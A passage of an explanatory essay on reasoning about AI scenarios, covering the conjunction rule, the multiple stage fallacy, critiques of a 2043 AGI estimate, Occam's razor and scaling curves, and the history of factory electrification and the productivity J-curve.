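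The conjunction rule applies only when one event is a special case of the other. "A breakthrough in continual learning leads to mass automation" is a special case of "mass automation happens", so it cannot be more probable. AI 2027 needs fast progress and Slopworld needs slow progress, so neither is a special case of the other.

A scenario with fewer conditions can easily be less probable than one with more. Snow in London on a given day in July is only one condition, but it almost never happens. A November day in London that is cool, mostly cloudy and shorter than twelve hours meets three conditions and is common. A scenario that needs one thing with a probability of 5 percent is far less likely than one that needs five things, each with a probability of 90 percent once the earlier ones have happened (0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent).

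The rule does settle some comparisons between AI scenarios. In the case of the criminals' campaign, "break-ins rise tenfold" is at least as probable as either "break-ins rise tenfold after a breakthrough in automated hacking" or "break-ins rise tenfold and nobody makes a breakthrough", because the first description leaves open whether a breakthrough happens.

### Two routes to the same outcome

To compare an existing-capability route with a breakthrough route, it helps to hold the outcome fixed. Let E be the automation of a quarter of office jobs within ten years, and let B be a breakthrough in continual learning in the same period. The numbers here are invented to show the method:

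- The breakthrough has a 60 percent chance of happening, so P(B) = 0.6.
- If it happens, the automation has a 40 percent chance, so P(E|B) = 0.4.
- If it does not happen, the automation has a 10 percent chance, so P(E|not B) = 0.1.

Suppose also that existing capabilities alone would bring about the automation with a probability of 0.1, whether or not the breakthrough happens. The total probability of the automation is then:

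P(E) = 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.04 = 0.28

The probability that the breakthrough happens and the jobs are automated is 0.24, and the probability that they are automated without it is 0.04. The 0.24 includes a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 that existing systems would have automated the jobs anyway. The probability of automation that doesn't need the breakthrough is therefore 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10, and the probability of automation that does need it is 0.24 − 0.06 = 0.18. With these numbers, the route with the extra technical condition is almost twice as likely as the route without it.

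The result depends on P(B), the probability of the breakthrough. The part that needs the breakthrough equals P(B) × (0.4 − 0.1), and the part that doesn't stays at 0.10.

| P(B) | Automation that does not need B | Automation that needs B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

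The breakthrough route becomes more likely than the existing-capability route when P(B) rises above 1/3. Someone who split the total into 0.24 and 0.04 would put this threshold at 0.2, because they would be asking whether a breakthrough happened rather than whether the automation needed one.

The comparison also depends on how much the breakthrough helps. If a is the chance that existing capabilities are enough and b is the chance of automation if the breakthrough happens, the two routes are equally likely when P(B), the probability of the breakthrough, equals a ÷ (b − a). If the breakthrough only raised the chance of automation from 0.1 to 0.15, this formula would give 2, which is too high to be a probability. The existing-capability route would therefore be more likely even if the breakthrough were certain.

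Slow adoption does not necessarily favour either route. If cautious managers and slow regulators halved both chances, to 0.05 and 0.2, the reversal would still come at 1/3. Slow adoption would favour the breakthrough route only if better AI were easier to adopt, perhaps because it needed less supervision or fewer changes to how an office works.

The example leaves out ordinary improvement. Better versions of known methods might automate the jobs without a breakthrough in continual learning. That would raise P(E|not B) above 0.1, and the extra probability would belong to an extrapolation scenario. The example also assumes that the prospect of a breakthrough doesn't affect how people use existing systems, but a firm might put off buying this year's software if it expected something much better soon.

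### "No breakthrough" is also a condition

The longer a story like Slopworld runs, the more it costs to assume that no breakthrough will spoil it.

If relevant breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate of r per year, the chance of none in T years is exp(−rT), where exp is the exponential function. This follows from dividing the T years into n short intervals. Each interval has about an rT ÷ n chance of containing a breakthrough, so the chance that none of them does is about (1 − rT ÷ n)^n, which approaches exp(−rT) as the intervals get shorter. With one breakthrough every five years on average (r = 0.2), the chance of none in ten years is exp(−2), or about 14 percent.

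| Average rate | Chance of none in 5 years | Chance of none in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| One every 20 years (r = 0.05) | 78% | 61% |
| One every 10 years (r = 0.1) | 61% | 37% |
| One every 5 years (r = 0.2) | 37% | 14% |
| One every 2 years (r = 0.5) | 8% | 0.7% |

The 60 percent chance of a breakthrough in the office example corresponds to about 0.09 breakthroughs a year, or one every eleven years. We need historical evidence to judge whether the real rate is nearer to 0.05 or 0.5.

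Now suppose that the criminals' campaign has a 30 percent chance of happening in the next ten years, whatever else researchers invent. If breakthroughs occur at an average rate of 0.2 per year, a writer who adds that none will occur in those ten years cuts the story's probability to about 4 percent.

Only breakthroughs that would spoil the scenario should count towards r. A new way to design proteins would not stop Slopworld's architects from losing their jobs. An AI that could detect when a task was beyond its abilities might save those jobs, if Vastum chose to use it. The rate of relevant breakthroughs for one scenario can therefore be much lower than the rate of breakthroughs for AI as a whole.

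Uncertainty about the rate makes a long wait more likely than the formula suggests. Suppose r is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of ten years without a breakthrough is the average of 61 percent and 3 percent, or 32 percent. Each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low, so we should lower our estimate of the chance of one in the next year. But if AI increasingly does the research, as it does in AI 2027, the rate should rise over time rather than stay constant.

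### Multiplying many stages

Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters gave too much probability to a story with an extra step. Forecasters can also give a story far too little probability by splitting it into many steps and multiplying the probabilities they assign to each. Yudkowsky named this the multiple stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) and disputes part of it.

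Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages is valid if each probability is conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. For three stages, P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B). Forecasters go wrong when they use P(B) and P(C) instead, which treats the stages as independent. Suppose that each of five stages has a 50 percent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is about 3 percent. If success at the first stage shows that conditions are favourable, so that each later stage has a 90 percent chance, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 33 percent.

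Yudkowsky's example was the American forecaster Nate Silver, who had described six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination might fail. Trump went on to win the nomination. Yudkowsky guessed that Silver had judged the later stages using his original view of Trump's support, even though winning the early contests would have shown that view to be wrong. Yudkowsky added that people find it hard to revise their views enough when they are only imagining a success.

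He also thinks forecasters forget that there may be several ways to reach a stage, or ways around it. People tend to choose middling probabilities when they are unsure, so anyone who lists enough stages can get a tiny overall probability for almost anything, and a sceptic will be tempted to list more.

The table in the previous section lists nine conditions each for Slopworld and AI 2027. These conditions are closely connected, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would give a meaningless figure (1 in 512 for both scenarios, if each condition had even odds). For instance, a government that serves the technology companies makes it much more likely that public opposition will fail and that public money will cover the companies' losses.

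Yudkowsky had attacked Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can be revived. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he saw only one realistic route to revival. He thinks the method is generally good. He points out that businesses use it to estimate what share of people will complete every step towards a purchase, and that it works pretty well.

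Sales are an easy case, though, because a business can measure how many customers get through each step, and every buyer has to go through all of them. Forecasters have no similar record of many attempts to build AGI, and an attempt could succeed in ways that are missing from their list.

A more recent dispute shows that forecasters can know about the fallacy and still disagree about who is committing it. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower humanity at 2.6 percent by multiplying the probabilities of five stages (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8). He had considered the fallacy and argued that he estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier stages had gone badly. He also pointed out that people make the opposite mistake when they fail to multiply the probabilities an argument needs. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence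 Research Institute, replied that it isn't enough for forecasters to tell themselves they are assuming the earlier stages went badly.

In Harms's example, multiplying probabilities produces a pessimistic forecast. Suppose humanity must survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and 99 percent seems a reasonable guess for each year. Multiplying gives a 63 percent chance of extinction within the century. But if people had lived safely beside such machines until 2093, they would have decades of evidence that the arrangement was safe, and 99 percent would probably be too low for that year. The same problem arises with the ten years without a breakthrough, because a forecaster who keeps the rate fixed learns nothing from them.

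### The 2043 estimate

*Transformative AGI by 2043 Is Less Than 1% Likely*, by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023), is probably the most detailed AI forecast of this kind. It defines transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. This is much more demanding than automating a quarter of office jobs, and Sanders said that he and Allyn-Feuer would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition. They listed ten conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

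| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers develop the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run, per human equivalent | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots become available | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
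| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |

The probabilities of the first five conditions multiply to about 1 percent, and those of all ten to 0.4 percent. For all ten to have even a 50 percent chance of being met, their probabilities would need to average about 93 percent.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the list treats alternatives as if all were necessary. AGI would need fewer chips if researchers found much more efficient algorithms, and a clever enough AI might manage with existing robot bodies. He compared the estimate to a sum of five random numbers, each equally likely to fall above or below its average. The sum has an even chance of being above its own average, because a high number can make up for a low one, but the chance that all five numbers are high is only 1 in 32. Christiano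 later withdrew part of this criticism after seeing that the estimate of running costs did include the possibility of AI much more efficient than the brain.

Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, so he and Allyn-Feuer had allowed for the connections between stages. Christiano answered that this does not help, and he is right about the example of the five numbers. If the numbers are independent, the probability that all five are high is 1 in 32, but the mistake is to assume that all five have to be high. Careful conditioning accounts for stages that tend to succeed together, but the estimate will still be wrong if it includes a stage that the outcome doesn't need.

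Christiano also thought that the forecast used the same evidence more than once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took the slow progress of self-driving cars as a sign that AI would struggle to learn physical tasks quickly. But they also held that neither the algorithms nor the computing power for AGI existed in 2023. Christiano argued that either shortage alone could explain the slow progress, which makes it poor evidence for a separate obstacle.

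Other critics in the online discussion of the estimate doubted that the conditioning had gone far enough. The 70 percent for war rested largely on the risk of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which made much of the world's chips. But that stage of the calculation is already conditional on massive growth in chip production, probably in many countries, which would make Taiwan less important. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that the estimate might have relied too much on where chip factories are now.

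The same critic pointed out that the list includes five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. He suggested three that could: an international race, an economic boom that pours money into AI, and an expensive early AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs. If each has a 5 percent chance of putting a late project back on schedule, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. That raises the total from 0.4 percent to about 14 percent. At 1 percent each, the total would be about 3 percent.

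The critic admitted a weakness in this reply. If AGI would otherwise miss the deadline by decades, a boom is unlikely to close the gap, whereas a small delay could make AGI miss a deadline it would otherwise have only just met. Even so, Sanders agreed that including such events was "very reasonable" and would give much higher numbers. Adding three unlikely events can raise the estimate more than thirtyfold, so "under 1 percent" does not deserve much confidence.

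Sanders defended the low overall probability as modest. He and Allyn-Feuer were unsure about every condition, and he thought the people who expected AGI soon were the confident ones. That would be a good argument if all ten conditions were necessary. If some are not, multiplying the probabilities turns doubts about each condition into unjustified near-certainty that AGI will not arrive soon.

Sanders suggested, and Christiano agreed, that the main source of their disagreement over the probabilities was how much AI will speed up its own development. If AI improves itself rapidly, better algorithms, lower running costs and better robots would be likely to arrive together, which would justify the high conditional probabilities. If it improves itself more slowly, each would remain a separate problem, and the low total would be easier to defend.

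*Disjunctive Arguments Can Be a Reverse Multiple-Stage Fallacy* describes the reverse mistake, in which forecasters overestimate the probability of an outcome by listing many ways it could happen. Someone who thinks of ten ways existing AI could cause a disaster, and gives each a 10 percent chance, gets a 65 percent chance of at least one if the ten are independent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). But the ten may all depend on the same thing, such as regulators failing to act, and some may really have only a 1 percent chance. Existing-capability scenarios are especially open to this mistake because it is easy to think of another way to misuse a system that everyone already has.

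## Does Occam's razor favour the scenario without a breakthrough?

The conjunction rule cannot rank Slopworld against AI 2027, because neither story is a special case of the other. Occam's razor covers more cases. It is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. A future without new inventions seems simpler than one with several, but there is more than one way to measure simplicity, and people who expect rapid progress can also use the razor to support their view.

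### What the razor recommends

Occam's razor is named after William of Ockham, who wrote that "plurality should not be posited without necessity". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* describes it as either a rule of belief, on which the simpler hypothesis is more likely to be true, or a working rule, on which we should only start with the simpler one. A hospital's security team following the working rule might plan first for attacks that use today's AI because those are easier to study, without thinking that better AI is unlikely.

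A hypothesis can be simple by having simple laws or by assuming few things, and these two kinds of simplicity often conflict. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit in the nineteenth century, astronomers could either complicate the laws of motion or assume an extra planet that nobody had seen. They assumed the planet, which turned out to be Neptune. A scenario without a breakthrough assumes fewer new things, but it may need a more complicated account of how AI progresses.

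In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ockham's Razor* (2026), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". If cause A is enough to explain an event, under the razor of silence we leave cause B out of the explanation and take no view on whether it exists, while under the razor of denial we conclude that B does not exist. Existing AI models are enough for the criminals' campaign against hospitals, so a writer who follows the razor of silence leaves breakthroughs out of that story. A writer who also claims that no breakthroughs will happen is applying the razor of denial, and needs separate evidence for that claim.

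### Are simpler hypotheses more likely to be true?

In 1921 the statisticians Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler laws a higher probability before looking at any data. In a later version by Jeffreys, each added unit of complexity halves a law's initial probability. A straight line, y = a + bx, therefore starts with a higher probability than a parabola, y = a + bx + cx².

The philosopher Karl Popper found a contradiction in this. The formula for the parabola, a + bx + cx², gives a straight line when c is zero. "The points lie on a straight line" is therefore a special case of "the points lie on some curve of this form", and by the conjunction rule it cannot be more probable. Jeffreys's defenders can avoid the contradiction by comparing the line only with curves in which c is not zero. Neither hypothesis then includes the other, so the conjunction rule no longer applies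 and the razor is the only basis for ranking them.

The straight line is the simpler hypothesis, but it leaves fewer possibilities open because it rules out every value of c except zero. Occam's razor favours claims that are simpler to state, even though such claims can be less probable under the conjunction rule because they rule out more. For example, "The length of task that AI can complete will double every four months until 2030" is a very simple forecast that could easily be wrong.

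Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, objects that Jeffreys's justification is circular, because if we start by giving simple hypotheses high probabilities, we will end up preferring them. A subtler argument gives a simple hypothesis and a complex one a 50 percent chance each. If the simple one can be true in one way and the complex one in ten, each version of the complex one gets 5 percent. If evidence then rules out nine of those ten versions, the simple hypothesis becomes ten times as likely as the complex one. Kelly replies that we could just as fairly have given all eleven possibilities the same chance at the start, and then the two that remained would be equally likely.

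### Noise and changes of mind

A more practical reason to prefer simple hypotheses is that complicated ones tend to fit noise. Anyone can draw a curve through every point on a graph by making it wiggly enough. If the points contain random errors, the wiggles will mostly follow the errors, and the curve will predict new points badly. Statisticians call this overfitting. In 1973 Hirotugu Akaike proposed a score that allows for it:

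score = log(probability of the data under the best-fitting version) − number of adjustable quantities

A parabola has one more adjustable quantity than a straight line, so it scores higher only if it raises the first term by more than 1. Kelly points out that this is an argument about prediction, not truth. With little data, a false but simple law may predict better than the true law if the true one has many adjustable quantities. Forecasters may not mind, since they want good predictions.

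Kelly himself justifies the razor by arguing that it leads to the truth with the fewest changes of mind. In his main example, a machine emits particles at irregular intervals. It will stop eventually, but nobody knows when, and the task is to work out the total. Someone who follows the razor always answers with the number seen so far, and so changes the answer at most once per particle. Suppose someone else has seen two particles but answers "three". If no more appear for a long time, that person must eventually go back to "two", and a third particle can then force a return to "three". Answering "three" early has added a change of mind that following the razor would have avoided.

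This result concerns the worst case, in which particles arrive at the worst times for someone guessing the total. If the machine has emitted about one particle a minute for an hour, the right answer by Occam's razor is still "sixty", but few people would bet that the machine has just stopped. *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* (Fitzpatrick, 2013) makes a related criticism, that Kelly's argument gives us no reason to trust the recommended theory's claims about the world. A forecaster who counted breakthroughs this way would never predict one before it happened, so the method doesn't help us decide whether to expect one by 2035.

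Sober doubts that any single justification covers every use of the razor. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that whether simplicity counts in a hypothesis's favour depends on what we already know about the subject. For AI scenarios, this means we need evidence about how AI progresses before we can say which kind of simplicity matters.

### No new inventions, or no end to the trend?

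People who doubt that breakthroughs will come can argue that a forecaster should not assume new inventions without a good reason. We know that today's AI exists and roughly what it can do, but nobody has seen the invention that would let an AI bookkeeper learn on the job.

Such caution has sometimes led scientists astray. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace used known means of travel, such as winds, ocean currents and floating ice, to explain why distant lands share some species. Rival theories added lost land bridges and, later, moving continents. Darwin criticised the land-bridge theories for going beyond the evidence, but geologists have since established that continents do move. Physicists also used to assume that the laws of nature do not distinguish between left and right. Kelly and Genin (2014), in *Complexity, Ockham’s Razor, and Truth*, note that simplicity favoured this assumption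 so strongly that disproving it led to a Nobel Prize.

People who expect rapid progress can reply that forecasters should not assume that something will stop a steady trend. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an early, influential version of this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), a response to GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had announced that May. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2, but had much the same design. Gwern had expected the gains from size to shrink by then, but wrote that "The scaling curves still are not bending". The model had improved about as much as earlier results predicted, and it could pick up new tasks from a few examples, although nobody had designed it to do so.

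The curves in question show a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. For GPT-3 and its smaller relatives, the loss followed a simple formula:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is the computing power used in training, measured in days of work by a machine that does a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these units, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times as much computing power, the formula gives about 1.24, which is 28 percent lower. A forecaster who expects the loss to stop falling sooner has to add something to the formula.

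Gwern's argument also favours a simple picture of intelligence, the scaling hypothesis, in which intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience on a very large scale. Gwern contrasted this with the approach of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose researchers, on Gwern's reading, believed they would have to invent and adjust the parts of a mind one by one. The scaling hypothesis needs hardly any inventions compared with DeepMind's approach, yet Gwern expected faster progress than DeepMind did. A preference for few inventions can therefore lead a forecaster to expect enormous change.

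Gwern admitted that the approach might fail if the models needed more text than existed, or if abstract reasoning required a different design. It was also unclear which abilities a lower loss would bring. The essay *larger language models may disappoint you* made this uncertainty its main objection. It predicted that later models would be useful but not "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. If so, the loss could keep falling smoothly without any improvement in the abilities people cared about.

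That prediction failed, since AI systems completed week-long software tasks in 2026. But their success does not show that scaling alone was enough, because developers had also invented reasoning models in the meantime.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern reported that the scaling curves still had not bent and forecast at least one major shift within two years that nobody could foresee. Gwern also predicted that continual learning would emerge if large models kept training on new data. A later note adds that research strongly supports this idea but developers do not yet use it. If Gwern is right, the AI bookkeeper needs no new method for continual learning.

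### Why the simplest rule may predict change

Of the two appeals to the razor, one keeps the world's contents the same and the other keeps its laws the same. Minimum description length, an idea from computer science, makes the difference clearer. It favours the hypothesis that takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the rule and whatever data the rule fails to predict.

Suppose a water tank contains 5 litres on the first day and gains one litre each day until day 1,000. The rule "the tank contains 5 litres" is very short, but it is wrong on 999 days. If each correction takes 10 bits, the corrections take almost 10,000 bits. The rule "start at 5 and add 1 each day" may take 20 bits more to state, but it needs no corrections. The shortest description of the past, including corrections, therefore predicts that the tank will be fuller tomorrow than ever before.

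AI's recent history resembles the tank's. A forecast that the systems of 2030 will be like today's keeps the world as similar as possible to the present, but it breaks the pattern of the past few years. It therefore needs a more complicated rule than continued growth does, something like "task length doubles every few months until a certain month, then stays the same". Picking out that month from 64 takes 6 bits, because 2⁶ = 64.

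This doesn't make a plateau unlikely, because a trend can stop in many different months. Suppose a forecaster gives a trend a 50 percent chance of continuing unbroken for the next 50 months, and divides the other 50 percent equally among the months in which it could break. An unbroken trend is then 50 times as likely as a break in any particular month, but only as likely as a break at some point in the 50 months. If 25 months pass without a break, the chance that the trend will last the full 50 rises to two thirds (0.5 ÷ 0.75).

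Kelly's objection applies here too. The forecaster could have given all 51 possibilities the same chance, in which case the unbroken trend would have started at only 2 percent. We need to know how long similar trends have lasted to decide which starting point is right, because we can't decide that by simplicity.

Description length also depends on the language used. Kelly uses an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" for things that are green until a certain date and blue afterwards, and "bleen" for the reverse. In English, a stone that stays green has a shorter description than one that turns blue on that date. In a language with only "grue" and "bleen", the stone that stays green has the longer description, because it changes from grue to bleen.

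Forecasters of AI face a more realistic version of this problem when they choose whether to plot progress against time or computing power. In Gwern's formula, each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by about 10 percent. If companies increase their computing power tenfold every year, the loss also falls by about 10 percent a year, and both rules fit the past equally well. But if investors lose patience and the next tenfold increase takes five years, the rule based on years predicts that progress will continue at the old pace, while the rule based on computing power predicts that it will slow sharply. Both rules are simple, so we can't use Occam's razor to choose between them. The rule based on computing power is the better guide because we have evidence that computing power, unlike the passage of time, helps cause the improvement.

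### Do simple methods make better forecasts?

If simple forecasts have usually been more accurate, we might trust the razor without settling any of these arguments. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, reviewed 32 papers containing 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods. In Wharton Magazine's *Importance of simple forecasting methods*, they later described this work as a test of Occam's razor. The evidence did not, on balance, favour complexity in any of the papers. In the 25 papers that gave numerical results, complex methods increased forecast error by 27 percent on average.

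Green and Armstrong give the example of a 1982 forecasting competition that used up to 997 data series. A simple method, which averages past values and gives more weight to recent ones, had 12.4 percent less error than a far more elaborate statistical one. They also report that forecasts of no change are hard to beat in many situations.

They tried to be fair to the other side by looking especially for studies in which complex methods had outperformed simple ones, and by asking researchers to check the summaries of their papers. But they also decided for themselves which methods counted as simple, and some researchers disagreed with how they had analysed the results of their paper on neural networks.

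The review counts a forecasting method as simple if the people who use the forecast can understand it, however many variables it has. It treats breaking a problem into parts as a simplification, although it warns that errors can multiply when a forecaster multiplies the parts together. By this definition, the estimate that gave transformative AGI less than a 1 percent chance by 2043 used a simple method, because anyone can follow how it multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions. The review is therefore no evidence that a forecast with fewer conditions is more accurate.

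Complex models have also had notable successes since then, such as predicting protein structures and improving climate forecasts. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), who cite these examples in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, conclude that simplicity helps prediction when it rests on sound assumptions and harms it when the assumptions are wrong. For an untested drug, "no effect" is a good first guess if most new drugs do nothing. For aspirin, whose effects on the body are well known, a model that assumes several side effects may predict better than one that assumes none.

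Very large formulas can be a surprising exception to the usual account of overfitting. In one demonstration, researchers generated points from a cubic curve, whose highest power is x³, and fitted four formulas to them. A straight line was too simple and predicted badly, while a cubic predicted well. A formula with powers up to x²⁰ fitted the noise and predicted badly, as the usual account would suggest, but one with powers up to x¹⁰⁰⁰ predicted well. The procedure for fitting such a large formula seems to favour smooth curves, so the result is simple in a sense, even though nobody required it to be. Researchers do not yet know how well such models handle entirely new situations, such as a world with much better AI.

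Dubova and colleagues distinguish two meanings of simplicity, which give opposite results for AI scenarios. A model can be simple because it has few components (such as causes or mechanisms) or because it is compatible with few outcomes. The forecast "People will misuse existing AI" has few components but fits almost any future, whereas AI 2027 has many components and a month-by-month timetable that fits very few futures. The misuse forecast is therefore simpler in the first sense and AI 2027 in the second, even though a narrow timetable makes a scenario less likely to come true.

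### Simple methods and scenarios with few inventions

A forecasting method's simplicity doesn't determine how much change it predicts. Gwern used one of the simplest methods, extending a straight line on a graph, to argue that AI would become far more capable. An economist using a model with hundreds of equations might conclude that AI will hardly affect employment. So even if simple methods are always more accurate, that isn't evidence that the future will contain few inventions.

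The usual explanation for why simple methods forecast well doesn't apply to scenarios either. An extra parameter in a formula makes forecasts worse because the forecaster adjusts it to fit past data, including some of the noise. Nobody fits an invention in a scenario to past data. It is a possible event, so we need to estimate how likely it is.

Forecasts of no change have a similar limitation. Green and Armstrong say such forecasts do well either because people know too little to improve on them or because they have good reason to think the situation is stable. AI's abilities have not been stable. The forecaster also has to choose what to hold constant, since assuming no change in what AI can do leads to a very different forecast for 2030 than assuming no change in how fast it improves.

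Scientists usually apply Occam's razor to theories that explain the same observations, asking, for example, whether those observations require an extra planet or particle. Slopworld and AI 2027 describe events that have not happened, so there are no observations to explain. The razor can help us choose between theories of how AI has progressed so far, and such a theory may then make one of the scenarios more likely. Huemer (2009) gives a similar warning about philosophy in *When Is Parsimony a Virtue?*. He examined four explanations of why simplicity is a virtue in science and found that none extends naturally to two well-known philosophical debates.

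### Stating and supporting each assumption

The razor is still useful for making all forecasters state and support each extra assumption, including those who expect a trend to end. Someone who has measured the water tank's capacity at 1,200 litres has an excellent reason to predict that the level will stop rising. In AI, a forecaster might expect progress to slow because developers will run out of good text. That is a proper reason, because other people can check how much text is left and whether synthetic data can replace it. "Trends always end" is a much weaker reason, because it gives no date.

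| Forecast | Extra assumption | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI learns on the job by 2030 | Someone finds a workable method, or larger models learn to do it | Prototypes that keep improving during months of real use |
| AI stops improving by 2030 | Some limit takes effect | Measurements of the remaining text, chips, electricity or money |
| AI improves at the same pace until 2030 | Computing power and better methods keep arriving | Funded data centres and a steady record of new methods |
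| Bad AI ruins institutions by 2035 | Voters, courts and professions fail to stop it for years | Cases in which known failures continued despite opposition |

Social assumptions need the same scrutiny as technical ones, but they are easy to overlook because institutions and voters already exist, so a story about them seems to assume nothing new. Slopworld requires those institutions to behave very differently from how they did when lawyers got into trouble for invented material and a charity withdrew its harmful chatbot. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, recommend that forecasts stay consistent with everything we know about the past and present. By that standard, the assumption that opposition fails for ten years needs as much support as the assumption that someone invents a new kind of neural network.

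Counting assumptions is not enough to compare scenarios, because a forecaster can split one assumption into as many as they like. Forecasters should also give evidence for each assumption and leave out any that the outcome does not need. The scenario of the criminals' campaign easily meets this standard if its author describes the models on sale, the hospitals' weak defences and the criminals' motives, and makes no claim about what researchers will invent.

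## How long does it take to deploy capabilities that already exist?

A scenario that needs no new technology still depends on people using existing technology. The criminals' campaign needs only a few groups of hackers to use it. Automating a quarter of office jobs would require thousands of firms to change how they work, and judging by the history of electricity, such changes can take decades.

### How factories adopted electricity

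Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machines in American factories, and only 3 percent of homes had electric light. David (1990) pointed out in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50 percent. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, put the motors' share at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after factories first used them.

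The layout of a steam-powered factory helps explain the delay. According to History News Network, a single huge engine drove all the machines through belts, so builders stacked the factory's floors around it. The machines had to stand where the power was, even if materials then had to travel back and forth between them.

Owners at first fitted electric motors into this old arrangement. Under "group drive", each motor turned a section of shafting that drove a group of machines, and the factory worked much as before. Larger gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines placed in the order of the work, and engineers could rearrange one department without stopping the others.

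Few owners wanted to abandon a working factory to get these gains. As an invented example, suppose an old steam plant costs $100,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost $80,000 a year to run, plus $30,000 a year for a new building. The total of $110,000 is more than the old plant costs, so the owner keeps the old plant. When it wears out, the owner has to pay for a new building anyway. Steam would then cost $130,000 a year and electricity $110,000, so the owner switches.

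David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, describe other causes of the delay. Electricity from large power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because electricity companies had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks. The benefits then arrived quickly. Total factor productivity, which compares output with the capital and labour used, had grown by less than 1 percent a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. From 1919 to 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

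David and Wright attribute this surge to rising wages as well as electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier, so employers had more reason to use workers' time well. We therefore can't tell from this history how long electricity alone would have taken to produce the surge.

It tells us even less about the number of years AI will take. A September 2026 paper by the consulting firm McKinsey's research institute puts the time from a technology's first commercial use to its peak effect on growth at about a century for steam, 40 years for electricity, and 25 years for computers and the internet. These periods are getting shorter, but three cases are too few to predict a fourth. Offices also get AI over the internet, so they don't need a new building. Their procedures, contracts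 and software are the equivalent of the old steam plant. These are cheaper to replace than a factory, but managers may likewise put off replacing them because they still work.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a firm costs money before it brings any in. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this can make a valuable technology look useless at first. Economists usually calculate productivity growth as what is left of output growth after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour:

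productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

A firm that trains its staff or redesigns a process is building a valuable asset, but national statistics mostly leave such assets out. Measured productivity is therefore too low in the early years, because measured output excludes the new asset. Later, measured productivity is too high, because the asset helps to produce ordinary goods but is still missing from measured capital, so its contribution is counted as extra productivity.

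Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around AI. We can value the redesign at the goods they would otherwise have produced.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers redesigning | Measured output | Output including the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
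| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1, although the firm is producing as much value as before. In year 3, measured productivity rises by 28 percent (115 ÷ 90). Even the increase of 15 units over year 0 overstates the improvement. The firm has invested 20 units in the redesign, and if investments normally earn 10 percent a year, 2 of the extra units are an ordinary return. Only the other 13 are a true gain in productivity. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, like the letter J.

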